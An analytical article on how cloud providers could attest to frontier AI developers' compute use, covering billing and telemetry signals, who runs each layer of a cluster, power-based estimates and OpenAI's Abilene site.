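# How much frontier AI compute could cloud providers attest to?

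## How cloud providers could attest to a developer's compute use

Cloud attestation is a proposed way to check AI companies' promises about how they develop their models. The company that hosts a developer's computers would sign statements about how much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) the developer used and for what kind of work, so that others wouldn't have to take the developer's word for it. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

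In July 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a letter from employees of AI companies that raised the need to verify that every company is really slowing down at the same time. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities until safety research catches up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal problems by the law firm Holland & Knight. A developer that keeps a promise to slow down loses ground to a rival that secretly breaks the same promise, so each has reason to ask how it would detect a violation.

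Compute suits the purpose because it is fairly easy to count and, unlike a new algorithm, hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks, in a building with enough power to run them. Developers often rent these chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from cloud companies, which can therefore already see the machines.

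### What the host already knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of the idea. It describes four roles for compute providers, modeled partly on banks, which governments already require to identify customers and report suspicious transfers. As securers, providers guard the buildings, networks and servers that hold a developer's models. As record keepers, they retain data on who used which machines and for how long. As verifiers, they go further and compare the customer's account of its work with the behavior of the machines. As enforcers, they can cut off a customer that breaks a rule, because they control the hardware. Attestation mostly needs record keeping and verification, and rivals could decide for themselves how to respond to a bad report.

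The case for attestation by cloud providers rests on the claim that they already hold most of the data they would need. They bill by the number and type of chips and the hours of use, and Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter those figures. Providers also track power draw and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can use such data to work out how much compute a workload consumed ("compute accounting") and what type of workload it was ("workload classification") without reading the customer's code or data. The most important type to identify is large-scale training, as opposed to inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

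A cloud provider can attest to the amount of compute a customer used much more reliably than to the type of work. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use gives a ceiling on what the customer could have computed, even if the provider doesn't know what the chips were doing. For the type of work, Heim and colleagues point to classifiers built on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, which told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers mostly generated the labeled workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware setups, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could send a false accusation to a regulator. Classification is even harder if a customer disguises a training run, but disguise wastes compute, which may deter customers when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

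A provider currently can't confirm which dataset a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the code or data. This limitation affects the proposals now under discussion. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors verifying the reports. But a safety experiment and an experiment in making models more capable may well look the same in power data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each developer log all its chip-hours by workload, and they acknowledge that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown without further auditing. An auditor can't use the provider's records to decide how a developer should label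 an experiment, but can compare the total in the developer's log with the provider's independent total.

Heim and colleagues built on a narrower scheme that Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Egan and Heim borrowed the banking rule that a business must establish who its client is. Providers would identify any customer whose total use passed a threshold, and its ultimate owners, and would report high-risk cases to the US government. The threshold would be measured in operations because providers can calculate these from chip-hours, and warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of it would leave time for the checks. Customers would also state what they wanted the compute for, but Egan and Heim admit that a provider would struggle to verify the answer, and they left companies that use their own chips largely to later work.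 Heim and colleagues address both problems in their 2024 paper, but they offer much more on the purpose of the computing than on companies that host themselves.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a developer promises its rivals not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ operations before the end of the year. (A 2023 US executive order used the same number as a reporting threshold.) The developer rents chips from two companies, Cloud B and Cloud C.

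The first step is a commitment, which must name things that a host can measure, such as a quantity of operations, a period or a kind of workload. Cloud B could not attest to a promise to "develop responsibly". The $10^{26}$ promise meets this requirement, but it concerns a single training run, while a cloud company's bill covers everything the customer did.

Next comes the record. Each cloud company logs the chips it assigned to the developer and the hours of use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the conversion, which it takes from Heim and colleagues:

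Compute (operations) = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the work actually reaches. Say Cloud B supplied 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and at 34% utilization the batch comes to about $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly half the limit. If Cloud B has no figure for utilization and has to assume full speed, the ceiling rises to about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, and its record no longer clears the developer of anything. So a good deal depends on whether the host measures utilization or merely guesses it. (Heim and colleagues put a $10^{26}$ run at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, also at 34%. The formula with the 16-bit peak gives about 38,000, so their number is best read as an order of magnitude.)

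Cloud B then signs an attestation, a statement by one party about another party's use of computing. It gives the dates, the chips used, the estimated number of operations, and perhaps how much of the activity looked like large-scale training. It does not include the developer's code, data or model.

It is less clear who should receive the attestation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which is about limits on restricted customers, proposes that providers send totals per customer twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, or to accredited auditors. If rivals had made a promise to each other and providers reported only suspected violations, the absence of reports would be poor evidence that everyone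 was complying. But rivals can't easily share their cloud bills with each other, because the bills are commercially sensitive and sharing them could raise antitrust problems. An auditor who sees the figures but publishes only a finding seems the most suitable recipient.

Finally, the auditor adds up the clouds' reports and compares the total with the developer's own declaration. If Cloud C also supplied 20,000 H100s for the same 90 days, each cloud's figure is well under the limit, but the sum is about $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, just over it. Deliberately splitting compute this way resembles what bankers call "structuring", where a customer splits one large transaction into several small ones to stay below a reporting threshold. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as having trained several smaller models. The clouds can check this because they meter the traffic in and out of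 each cluster, and two halves of one training run would have to communicate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger test, in which a data center that both sides trust re-runs part of a declared workload to confirm that it took place.

This is still not enough, because the developer promised *not* to do something. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that to prove such a negative, a developer has to account for all its compute. If it had another 40,000 H100s that nobody reports on, it could train the forbidden model there while Cloud B and Cloud C reported truthfully. Lifland makes the same point about agreements to slow down in general, where the obvious way to cheat is to do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. A scheme's effectiveness therefore depends on its coverage,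 the share of a stated quantity of compute, or of training runs, to which a qualified outside party could attest.

### What has to be true of the host

The example assumed that an outside company runs the chips and sees enough of what happens on them. Testing that assumption requires distinguishing two roles that the word "host" can cover. A *cloud operator* runs the chips as a service, which includes provisioning the servers, managing the network and billing the customer. A *site operator* runs the building, the power and the cooling, and may have no access to the chips at all. Sometimes one company does both jobs. A *dedicated cluster* is a large group of connected AI chips that one customer has to itself, whoever owns it. A cloud operator may still run every server in a dedicated cluster, so it may be able to see some of what happens there.

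The assumption can fail in three ways. First, the provider may not be an outside company. When a developer or its parent runs its own data centers, the provider and the customer are the same entity, so a signed statement from the provider is no more independent than the developer's own. Heim and colleagues include such companies in their scheme so that none can avoid it by calling its compute use "internal", but they accept that verification is weaker in these cases and may need direct inspection by a regulator.

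The outside company may instead see too little. This can happen when a site operator supplies only power and cooling, or when a cloud operator rents out "bare metal", meaning whole physical servers on which the customer controls all the software. Heim and colleagues note that a bare-metal provider still controls its network, so it can see some of what the customer does, though less than it otherwise would.

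Attestation can also fail when a cloud provider sees plenty of a developer's compute use but isn't independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues name OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon as developers with close financial ties to their providers, and they warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both partners gain from fast progress. A provider that owns no part of a developer may still depend on it for a large part of its revenue. Deciding whether that should disqualify the provider requires a judgment about its incentives, and the cluster's logs won't help much with that.

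### Why the hyperscalers' share is not coverage

Ownership of AI compute is a starting point for estimating how much the cloud companies could attest to. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (the large cloud and data-center owners Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Its newsletter rounds this to "about two-thirds".) Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. H100e measures capacity, and two fleets with the same H100e can differ in how much useful work they do.

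Most of that 71% has little to do with frontier developers that rent compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The hyperscalers' other chips are used for ordinary cloud customers, advertising, search and other work. An attestation scheme could cover all of these chips without revealing anything about a frontier training run.

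Google owns the most AI compute, around 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, and Google would be vouching for itself if it attested to that use. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, and as an outside company it could usefully attest to Anthropic's use of them. Whether Google's chips count toward coverage therefore depends on who is using them at the time.

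The ownership figure also misses compute that might count. CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), supplies OpenAI but is not one of the five. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, though the chips it keeps for its own developer have no outside host. Ownership also does not determine who runs the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft gets some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. That puts two companies between the chips and the developer, and possibly only one of them keeps the logs an auditor would want.

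## Who runs each layer of a cluster and what they can observe

The first step in estimating coverage is to sort clusters by who runs them. Several companies usually have a hand in a large cluster, and they don't all see the same things. It helps to split the cluster into five layers and ask which company holds each:

- land and power: the site, its grid connection and any generators
- the building: the halls, the cooling and the electrical equipment
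- the chips: the AI chips, the servers that contain them and the network between the servers
- the control plane: the software that assigns, starts, stops and monitors the servers
- the training software: the developer's code, its data and its instructions for each job

At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, almost every layer belongs to a different company. *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a feature in the data center trade magazine DCD, names Lancium as the campus owner, Crusoe as the builder, and Oracle as the tenant that supplies OpenAI with chips. Lancium could give an auditor detailed information about the land but almost nothing about a training run. A company can attest to training only if it has measurements from the chips, the network or the control plane.

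### Five arrangements

In an ordinary cloud rental, the developer uses servers from a provider's shared stock. The developer usually gets virtual machines, which are software versions of a server that run on the provider's management layer (the hypervisor). The provider controls everything below the training software, though it may lease the building.

The division of work is the same in a dedicated cluster inside a provider's cloud, but the provider reserves the chips for one customer, often for years. One example is Project Rainier, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes as a group of data centers that Amazon set up to supply Anthropic.

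A developer that rents bare metal from a neocloud controls the operating system and everything above it. The neocloud still owns the servers and runs the network. It may lease the data center space, as CoreWeave does at a former Bitcoin mine near Dallas that serves OpenAI.

A developer can also lease a building and fill it with its own chips. The landlord is then a site operator, with no cloud operator between it and the developer. Finally, a developer or its parent company can own and run the whole campus.

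| Arrangement | Land and power | Building | Chips | Control plane | Training software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Provider or landlord | Provider or landlord | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Dedicated cluster in a provider's cloud | Provider or landlord | Provider or landlord | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Bare metal from a neocloud | Neocloud or landlord | Neocloud or landlord | Neocloud | Shared: the neocloud supplies servers, and either side may schedule jobs | Developer |
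| Leased building, developer's chips | Landlord | Landlord | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's own campus | Developer, with power from a utility | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The next table shows which signals reach an outsider, meaning any company other than the developer and its parent. Most signals are telemetry, which means measurements a system reports about itself, such as chip activity, power draw and network traffic.

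| Arrangement | Invoices and chip-hours | Server health counters | Network traffic | Job schedules | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Provider | Provider, in part | Provider | Only if the provider runs the scheduler | Provider |
| Dedicated cluster in a provider's cloud | Provider | Provider, in part | Provider | Only if the provider runs the scheduler | Provider |
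| Bare metal from a neocloud | Neocloud | Hardware faults; more if the customer runs monitoring software | Neocloud | Only if the neocloud runs the scheduler | Neocloud and any landlord |
| Leased building, developer's chips | Chip seller knows the sale, not the hours | None by default | At most, traffic leaving the site | None | Landlord |
| Developer's own campus | Chip seller knows the sale, not the hours | None by default | At most, traffic leaving the site | None | Utility |

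The two cloud arrangements have the same entries in this table because the provider keeps its instruments when it reserves a cluster for one customer. What outsiders can observe drops sharply in the fourth row, where there is no outside cloud operator. Even the utility's reading in the last row can understate electricity use, because power generated on site doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Abilene gets some of its power from on-site gas generators, and a developer could do the same on its own campus.

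### What providers can see, collect and keep

Providers may not collect every measurement they could, or keep the ones they collect for long. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often already collected data that would help classify a workload, because they used it to tune their services. The providers' technical documentation is more detailed, but it consists of the companies' own claims.

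AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes strict limits on its own access. According to AWS (2024), every server type that its main rental service has launched since the start of 2018 runs on a platform called Nitro. Nitro moves much of the provider's work off the customer's server. Separate cards handle input and output, a security chip protects the firmware, and a deliberately small hypervisor keeps customers apart. AWS states that nobody can log in to these servers, read the memory of a customer's machine or read the data on its encrypted storage. Maintenance staff can only send a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Because of these limits, AWS staff sometimes can't debug a rare fault in place and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

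AWS can count a developer's servers and hours, but it can't look inside a server to check what the developer is training. Because AWS's own cards carry the server's input and output, it could also measure how much data goes in and out. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro's components only answer commands and never start a communication, so such measurements have to come through defined channels. According to AWS's *Operator access*, AWS also logs its operators' actions in enough detail to trace each to one person, which could help an auditor who suspected AWS's staff of altering records.

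Oracle's bare-metal service leaves more to the customer. Oracle advertises that it installs "zero software" on these servers, with no hypervisor or management agents, and that a separate network card isolates each customer. Yet Oracle's *High Performance Computing Metrics* lists measurements an auditor would want, which Oracle samples every ten seconds. They include each chip's activity, memory use and power draw, and the bytes each server sends and receives over RDMA, a fast network through which servers read and write each other's memory.

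The two claims are compatible because the measurements exist only on servers where someone has enabled a monitoring plugin. Customers control their servers, so they can presumably leave the plugin off. Oracle also files the readings under the customer's account, and lets the customer adopt a policy that allows Oracle to manage faults. Separately, Oracle monitors bare-metal hardware for failures. Its *Compute Health Monitoring for Bare Metal Instances* describes emails that warn customers about faulty memory, processors and other parts within one business day. Such an email shows that a server exists and has a broken part, but is little help in determining what the server computed.

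CoreWeave appears to watch more closely. While a customer's work is running, it collects telemetry through the server's own software ("in-band") and through separate management hardware ("out-of-band"), and it monitors logs for anomalies. It also tests InfiniBand, the network that connects the servers, several times a day.

How much of this continues depends on which services the customer chooses. Most customers need a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which servers, and CoreWeave offers managed versions built on two common systems, Kubernetes and Slurm. According to CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle*, when a customer uses neither, the company still sets up firmware at delivery, detects faults on the InfiniBand network, and checks the cabling and layout. CoreWeave would then still know how the servers are connected, but it would no longer run the scheduler that records the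 jobs.

AWS and CoreWeave also protect customer data differently. AWS claims a technical barrier that even its most senior staff can't bypass. CoreWeave has a policy of accessing customer data only as needed for critical operations, which leaves other access technically possible. This difference matters a lot to a developer deciding how much monitoring to accept, but less to an attestation scheme, since counting compute doesn't require the customer's data.

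Providers usually regain the control they give up on a bare-metal server through a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer on a card separate from the server's main processors. CoreWeave manages its servers through software on a DPU and can change network settings or update firmware without a virtual machine. NVIDIA has a similar tool for bare-metal fleets, which treats the customer's machine as untrustworthy and uses the DPU to enforce isolation. But a DPU doesn't give the provider the counters inside the AI chips, which Heim and colleagues list as difficult to collect on bare metal.

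NVIDIA could become an outside observer, even on a campus that a developer owns. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program installed on each server to send telemetry on the chips and network to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA offers the service free to chip owners, operators and cloud tenants, and publishes the program's code so that they can check what it collects. A developer that enrolled its whole fleet would give NVIDIA a fairly complete view of chip activity. But enrollment is voluntary, and the service doesn't cover unenrolled servers or other companies' hardware.

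Fleet Intelligence also offers "attestation", which here means a check on the chip itself, not a cloud provider's signed statement about compute use. The chip signs measurements of its firmware, and NVIDIA compares them with known good values. A pass confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but it doesn't show what the chip is being used to train.

Public information about what providers keep is harder to find. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing customers' use. Billing records probably survive longest, because providers are legally required to keep financial records. CoreWeave keeps historical test data to predict failures, but it runs those tests on idle servers, so the data describes the hardware rather than the customer's work. Taking one measurement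 every ten seconds produces 8,640 readings a day per chip, or 864 million across 100,000 chips, and a provider may see little reason to store them once the fault they relate to has passed. If a scheme needs telemetry from a whole training run, the contract should set the retention period before the run starts.

### What each signal proves

Invoices and chip-hours prove how many chips a named customer had, of which type and for how long. On their own, they give only an upper bound on the compute used, which Heim and colleagues call "theoretical" compute. Hardware measurements give a lower and more accurate bound, "empirical" compute, but even this may overstate the compute used for a single training run, because some of the operations may have belonged to other work. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer that splits a run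 between providers could stay under a limit on total compute at each one while computing fast enough to raise suspicion.

An outsider who knows only the size of the bill can work backward from it:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. A spending rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour give about 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI, Epoch AI also had a separate estimate from electrical power. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e from spending and 1.74 million from power. They are further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because the spending estimate relies on more assumptions, particularly about prices and how quickly the bill grew during the year. A provider attesting from its own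 invoices would avoid these assumptions, since it knows the chip-hours directly.

Server health counters show when chips were active. A reading such as Oracle's chip utilization can't go straight into the formula for compute, because it measures the percentage of time a chip is active, while the formula needs the fraction of peak speed. A chip can be active all day and still reach only 35% of its peak. Counters that record operations by numerical precision would come much closer to a direct count, but Heim and colleagues describe such detailed telemetry on an individual customer as unusual.

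The provider's own activity can also show up in the counters. CoreWeave runs hourly tests that occupy every chip on an idle server for 20 to 30 minutes. These tests appear as spikes in the same utilization charts as customers' work, so an auditor would have to subtract them.

Network traffic helps show which servers worked together. This matters for a limit on single training runs, because 20,000 chips that never exchange data are not training one model in the usual way. But an observer may see only part of the traffic. In NVIDIA's design for large clusters, DPUs handle traffic in and out of the cluster, a separate Ethernet or InfiniBand network connects the servers, and NVLink joins the most closely connected chips. A provider that monitors only the DPUs would miss most training traffic.

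Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to involve heavy traffic inside the cluster and little traffic with the outside. The expectation of little outside traffic is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure told DCD in 2025 that the company was looking at training across several campuses, possibly spread over a whole country, which would require a great deal of bandwidth between them. A campus taking part in such a run could send out large amounts of data. To interpret that traffic, a provider would need to know where it was going, and a different provider might run the campus at the other end.

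Job schedules can show how a developer divided its cluster, including the start, end and size of each job. They are probably the best routine evidence for distinguishing one huge run from many small ones. But the developer names its own jobs, and some work never enters the schedule. CoreWeave warns that Slurm and Kubernetes don't track processes that someone starts by logging in to a server remotely, outside a scheduled job. A schedule is therefore more convincing alongside chip and network readings for the same hours. NVIDIA's Mission Control software combines these, so a cloud operator that ran it could compare each job with the activity it produced. If the developer runs the software itself, the developer can make that comparison instead of the operator.

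### What a power reading can establish

Power draw is the only signal in the table that an outsider can observe under all five arrangements. To see how much it can establish, suppose a landlord leases a building to a developer, which fills it with its own NVIDIA GB200 chips. For 60 days the landlord measures a steady 200 MW of IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads.

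Epoch AI estimates that each GB200 needs about 2,090 W at its peak. That is 1,833 W for the chip's share of its server, multiplied by 1.14 for other IT equipment. Each chip counts as 2.53 H100e. At an H100's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, the calculation runs:

1. 200,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 95,700 chips
2. 95,700 × 2.53 ≈ 242,000 H100e
3. 242,000 × $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations

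H100e compares chips at 8-bit precision. The third line assumes 16-bit work runs at half the speed on both chips, so the ratio stays the same. This gives a ceiling of about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ 16-bit operations. At 35% utilization, the chips would have performed about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

The answer depends heavily on things the landlord may not know. Epoch AI's figures make it possible to change one assumption at a time:

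| Assumption | H100e behind a 200 MW reading |
|---|---|
| GB200 chips, IT power only | 242,000 |
| Other IT equipment adds nothing, or adds 35% instead of 14% | 276,000 or 204,000 |
| The 200 MW includes cooling and other building loads | 142,000 to 220,000 |
| H100 chips instead of GB200 | 138,000 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips instead of GB200 | 151,000 |

A landlord that has never seen the chips could be wrong by a factor of almost two. In addition, 2,090 W is what a chip needs at its peak. If the chips draw less, the same reading could come from more of them, and $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ is no longer a strict ceiling. An auditor should ask for the building's maximum IT capacity as well as the meter readings.

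Suppose the developer has promised not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The ceiling is 12 times that limit, and the estimate at 35% utilization is four times the limit, so the power reading can't rule out a violation. It can't prove one either, because the developer could have spent the 60 days serving users or running thousands of experiments. With the same chips and period, the ceiling would fall below $10^{26}$ only for a site drawing less than about 16 MW. Power readings alone could therefore rule out a violation at a small site, but not at the kind of site where frontier training takes place.

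The 60-day total doesn't distinguish training from inference, but a second-by-second record might. Heim and colleagues cite research suggesting that power use over time can distinguish the two, and DCD reports that utilities worry about the massive swings in demand that a single coordinated cluster can cause. But developers have good reasons to remove those swings. OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a paper in August 2025 on stabilizing the power of training data centers, and xAI runs the power for its Colossus site through large batteries. If the meter is on the grid side, the batteries could smooth out much of the pattern that would indicate training, even if no one intended to hide it.

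### Whether a single tenant makes attestation easier

Dedicated clusters are arguably easier to attest to than ordinary cloud rental, because every chip-hour belongs to one known customer. The landlord's power meter is also more useful, since all the power in the building goes to that developer. In a shared cloud, the provider has to work out which customer used which chips, and a developer could hide its usage behind several accounts or a reseller.

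I think of the argument as correct for promises about total compute.

If a developer has promised to stay below a chip-hour limit, the provider of a dedicated cluster can attest to its part of the total with very little analysis. An auditor still has to add the chip-hours from the developer's other clusters.

The argument is much weaker for promises about a single training run. When an ordinary cloud customer goes from 1,000 chips to 20,000 for three months, its bill visibly changes. Heim and colleagues treat a request for tens of thousands of connected chips as a clue in itself that a customer intends to train a large model. The tenant of a dedicated cluster makes that request once and then pays for the same chips every hour for years, so its bill stays flat whatever it runs on them. Over a year, the 242,000 H100e in the example could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations at 35%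 utilization. That is enough for 26 separate runs at the $10^{26}$ limit or one run at 26 times the limit, and the tenant would get the same invoices in either case.

The provider also may not be able to tell from chip activity whether a cluster is being used for a large training run. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of AI cloud companies, notes that frontier developers have a giant backlog of low-priority experiments that can fill any spare servers. A dedicated cluster can therefore look busy all the time, even without a large training run. The provider needs network data or job schedules to tell the difference, and the tenant of a bare-metal cluster may not share its schedules.

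The assumption that a cluster has one known customer also needs checking, because cloud companies sell access to developers' models through their own services. Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run these models, and estimates that this use made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A provider attesting to a developer's total compute would have to say whether it included those chips.

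### Questions that classify a site

An analyst can place most sites in one of the five arrangements, and judge what an outsider could attest to, by asking:

1. Who can start, stop and reassign the servers? That company is the cloud operator. If it is the developer or its parent, the site has no outside cloud operator.
2. What does the developer pay for? A bill for chip-hours points to a cloud operator, and a bill for space and power points to a landlord.
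3. Who controls the operating system, and is the provider's monitoring software switched on?
4. Who runs the network between the servers, and who runs the job scheduler?
5. Which of these records does the outside company keep, for how long, and may it show them to an auditor?
6. Does the outside company have a financial stake in the developer, or depend on it for much of its revenue?

The most common mistake is to confuse the building's owner with the cloud operator. News reports often name a site after the company that builds it, because construction is visible. At the former Bitcoin mine near Dallas, Core Scientific is the landlord, but OpenAI's infrastructure director told DCD that OpenAI deals with CoreWeave. An analyst who looked only at Core Scientific would miss CoreWeave, the cloud operator, and conclude that the outside company can observe little more than power.

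A cloud company's software can run on clusters that the company doesn't operate. SemiAnalysis reports that CoreWeave has licensed its Slurm software to customers that use it on clusters outside CoreWeave. Finding that software on a cluster therefore doesn't show that CoreWeave runs the cluster or can observe it.

The AWS term "no operator access" can mislead. It means that staff can't reach the customer's data, but AWS still has to know which servers to bill for.

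Analysts can also count the same chips twice. DCD notes that some of the work OpenAI contracts to large cloud companies may run in CoreWeave's data centers. CoreWeave could then invoice the cloud company, and the cloud company could invoice OpenAI, for the same chip-hours. Both invoices would be genuine, but an auditor who added them would overstate both OpenAI's compute and the share of it that outsiders can see.

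## The clusters that OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI and Anthropic should be the easiest developers to cover, because Epoch AI finds that their cloud partners own virtually all of the compute they use. An outside company therefore bills them for almost every chip. But what that company can observe varies by site, and much of OpenAI's fleet is hard to tie to a particular site.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Both estimates start from electrical power figures that OpenAI supplied for itself and for Anthropic.

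### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power. It reported having about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI first adjusts the 1.9 GW figure. OpenAI rounded its figures, so the true number could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. OpenAI may also have counted the power of whole facilities, including cooling, instead of IT power alone. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, partly because it would leave OpenAI with a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. After these adjustments, and a slight upward one for errors in OpenAI's own total, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power.

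Epoch AI then has to infer which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added to OpenAI's fleet each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. This gives 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt. The mix matters a lot, because by Epoch AI's power figures for each chip, 1,950 MW could run either about 1.34 million H100s or enough GB200s to provide 2.36 million H100e.

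Anthropic has published no such figure. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. It treats the number as potentially biased and allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Anthropic also uses three families of chips: Nvidia's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI finds that the Nvidia and Google fleets need about the same power for the same compute, so it only has to estimate the share of power that goes to Trainium2 chips, which it puts at 52%. The calculation is then roughly:

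1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 H100e per MW) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The Trainium share has little effect: raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the median from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. The total depends mainly on OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic, and there is some evidence against that figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less power-efficient, or that the two companies' accounts may differ. The main public estimate of Anthropic's fleet still relies on what OpenAI told its investors, though Amazon and Google could settle most of this from their own billing records.

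The end-2025 figures are also becoming outdated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's 2026 compute budget is $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025, and Epoch AI expects its capacity to more than triple. Estimates for single campuses run to November 2026, so dividing a campus's November capacity by a company's end-2025 total would greatly overstate the campus's share.

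### Abilene, from the land up

Abilene is OpenAI's best-documented cluster. It is on Lancium's campus, and Lancium and Crusoe are jointly responsible for its power supply, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Crusoe, which built the data center, raised money for it with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and was to operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secured $11.6 billion for a massive data center*. Oracle took a 15-year lease on the site and agreed to supply the hardware, and OpenAI leases server capacity through Oracle.

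Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists the data center as "operated by" Crusoe, which could mislead an analyst looking for the cloud operator, since Crusoe is the site operator. Crusoe should be able to measure the power going into each building, which would give an auditor a useful but limited check on Oracle's chip count. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so dividing Crusoe's readings by peak wattage per chip would miss 20–40% of the chips.

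Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle could own the chips without being the cloud operator if it leased the machines to OpenAI and left OpenAI to run them. A fact sheet from September 2025 is better evidence that Oracle is the operator. In it, Oracle (2025) states that the campus is "already up and running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure" and that this service lets OpenAI train and run its models. If so, Oracle provisions the servers and bills for them, and Abilene is a dedicated cluster in a provider's cloud.

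The fact sheet is promotional, however, and leaves out the details that matter most for attestation. It doesn't specify whether OpenAI rents virtual machines or bare metal at Abilene, or who runs the job scheduler. If OpenAI rents bare metal, Oracle could observe much the same things as a neocloud.

On Oracle's earnings call on September 10, 2026, Clay Magouyrk, an Oracle executive, said that the company had "delivered to the customer" six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and doesn't run the facility. The statement doesn't show which of the two products Oracle provides, since a cloud company delivers capacity whether or not it keeps its monitoring software on the servers.

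heise online reports that CoreWeave is building the server infrastructure at Abilene and will receive $11.9 billion, but Oracle's fact sheet names only Crusoe as its development partner there, and Epoch AI's entry doesn't mention CoreWeave. heise online may have confused Abilene with CoreWeave's separate work for OpenAI. If the report is correct, CoreWeave would also hold some of the records.

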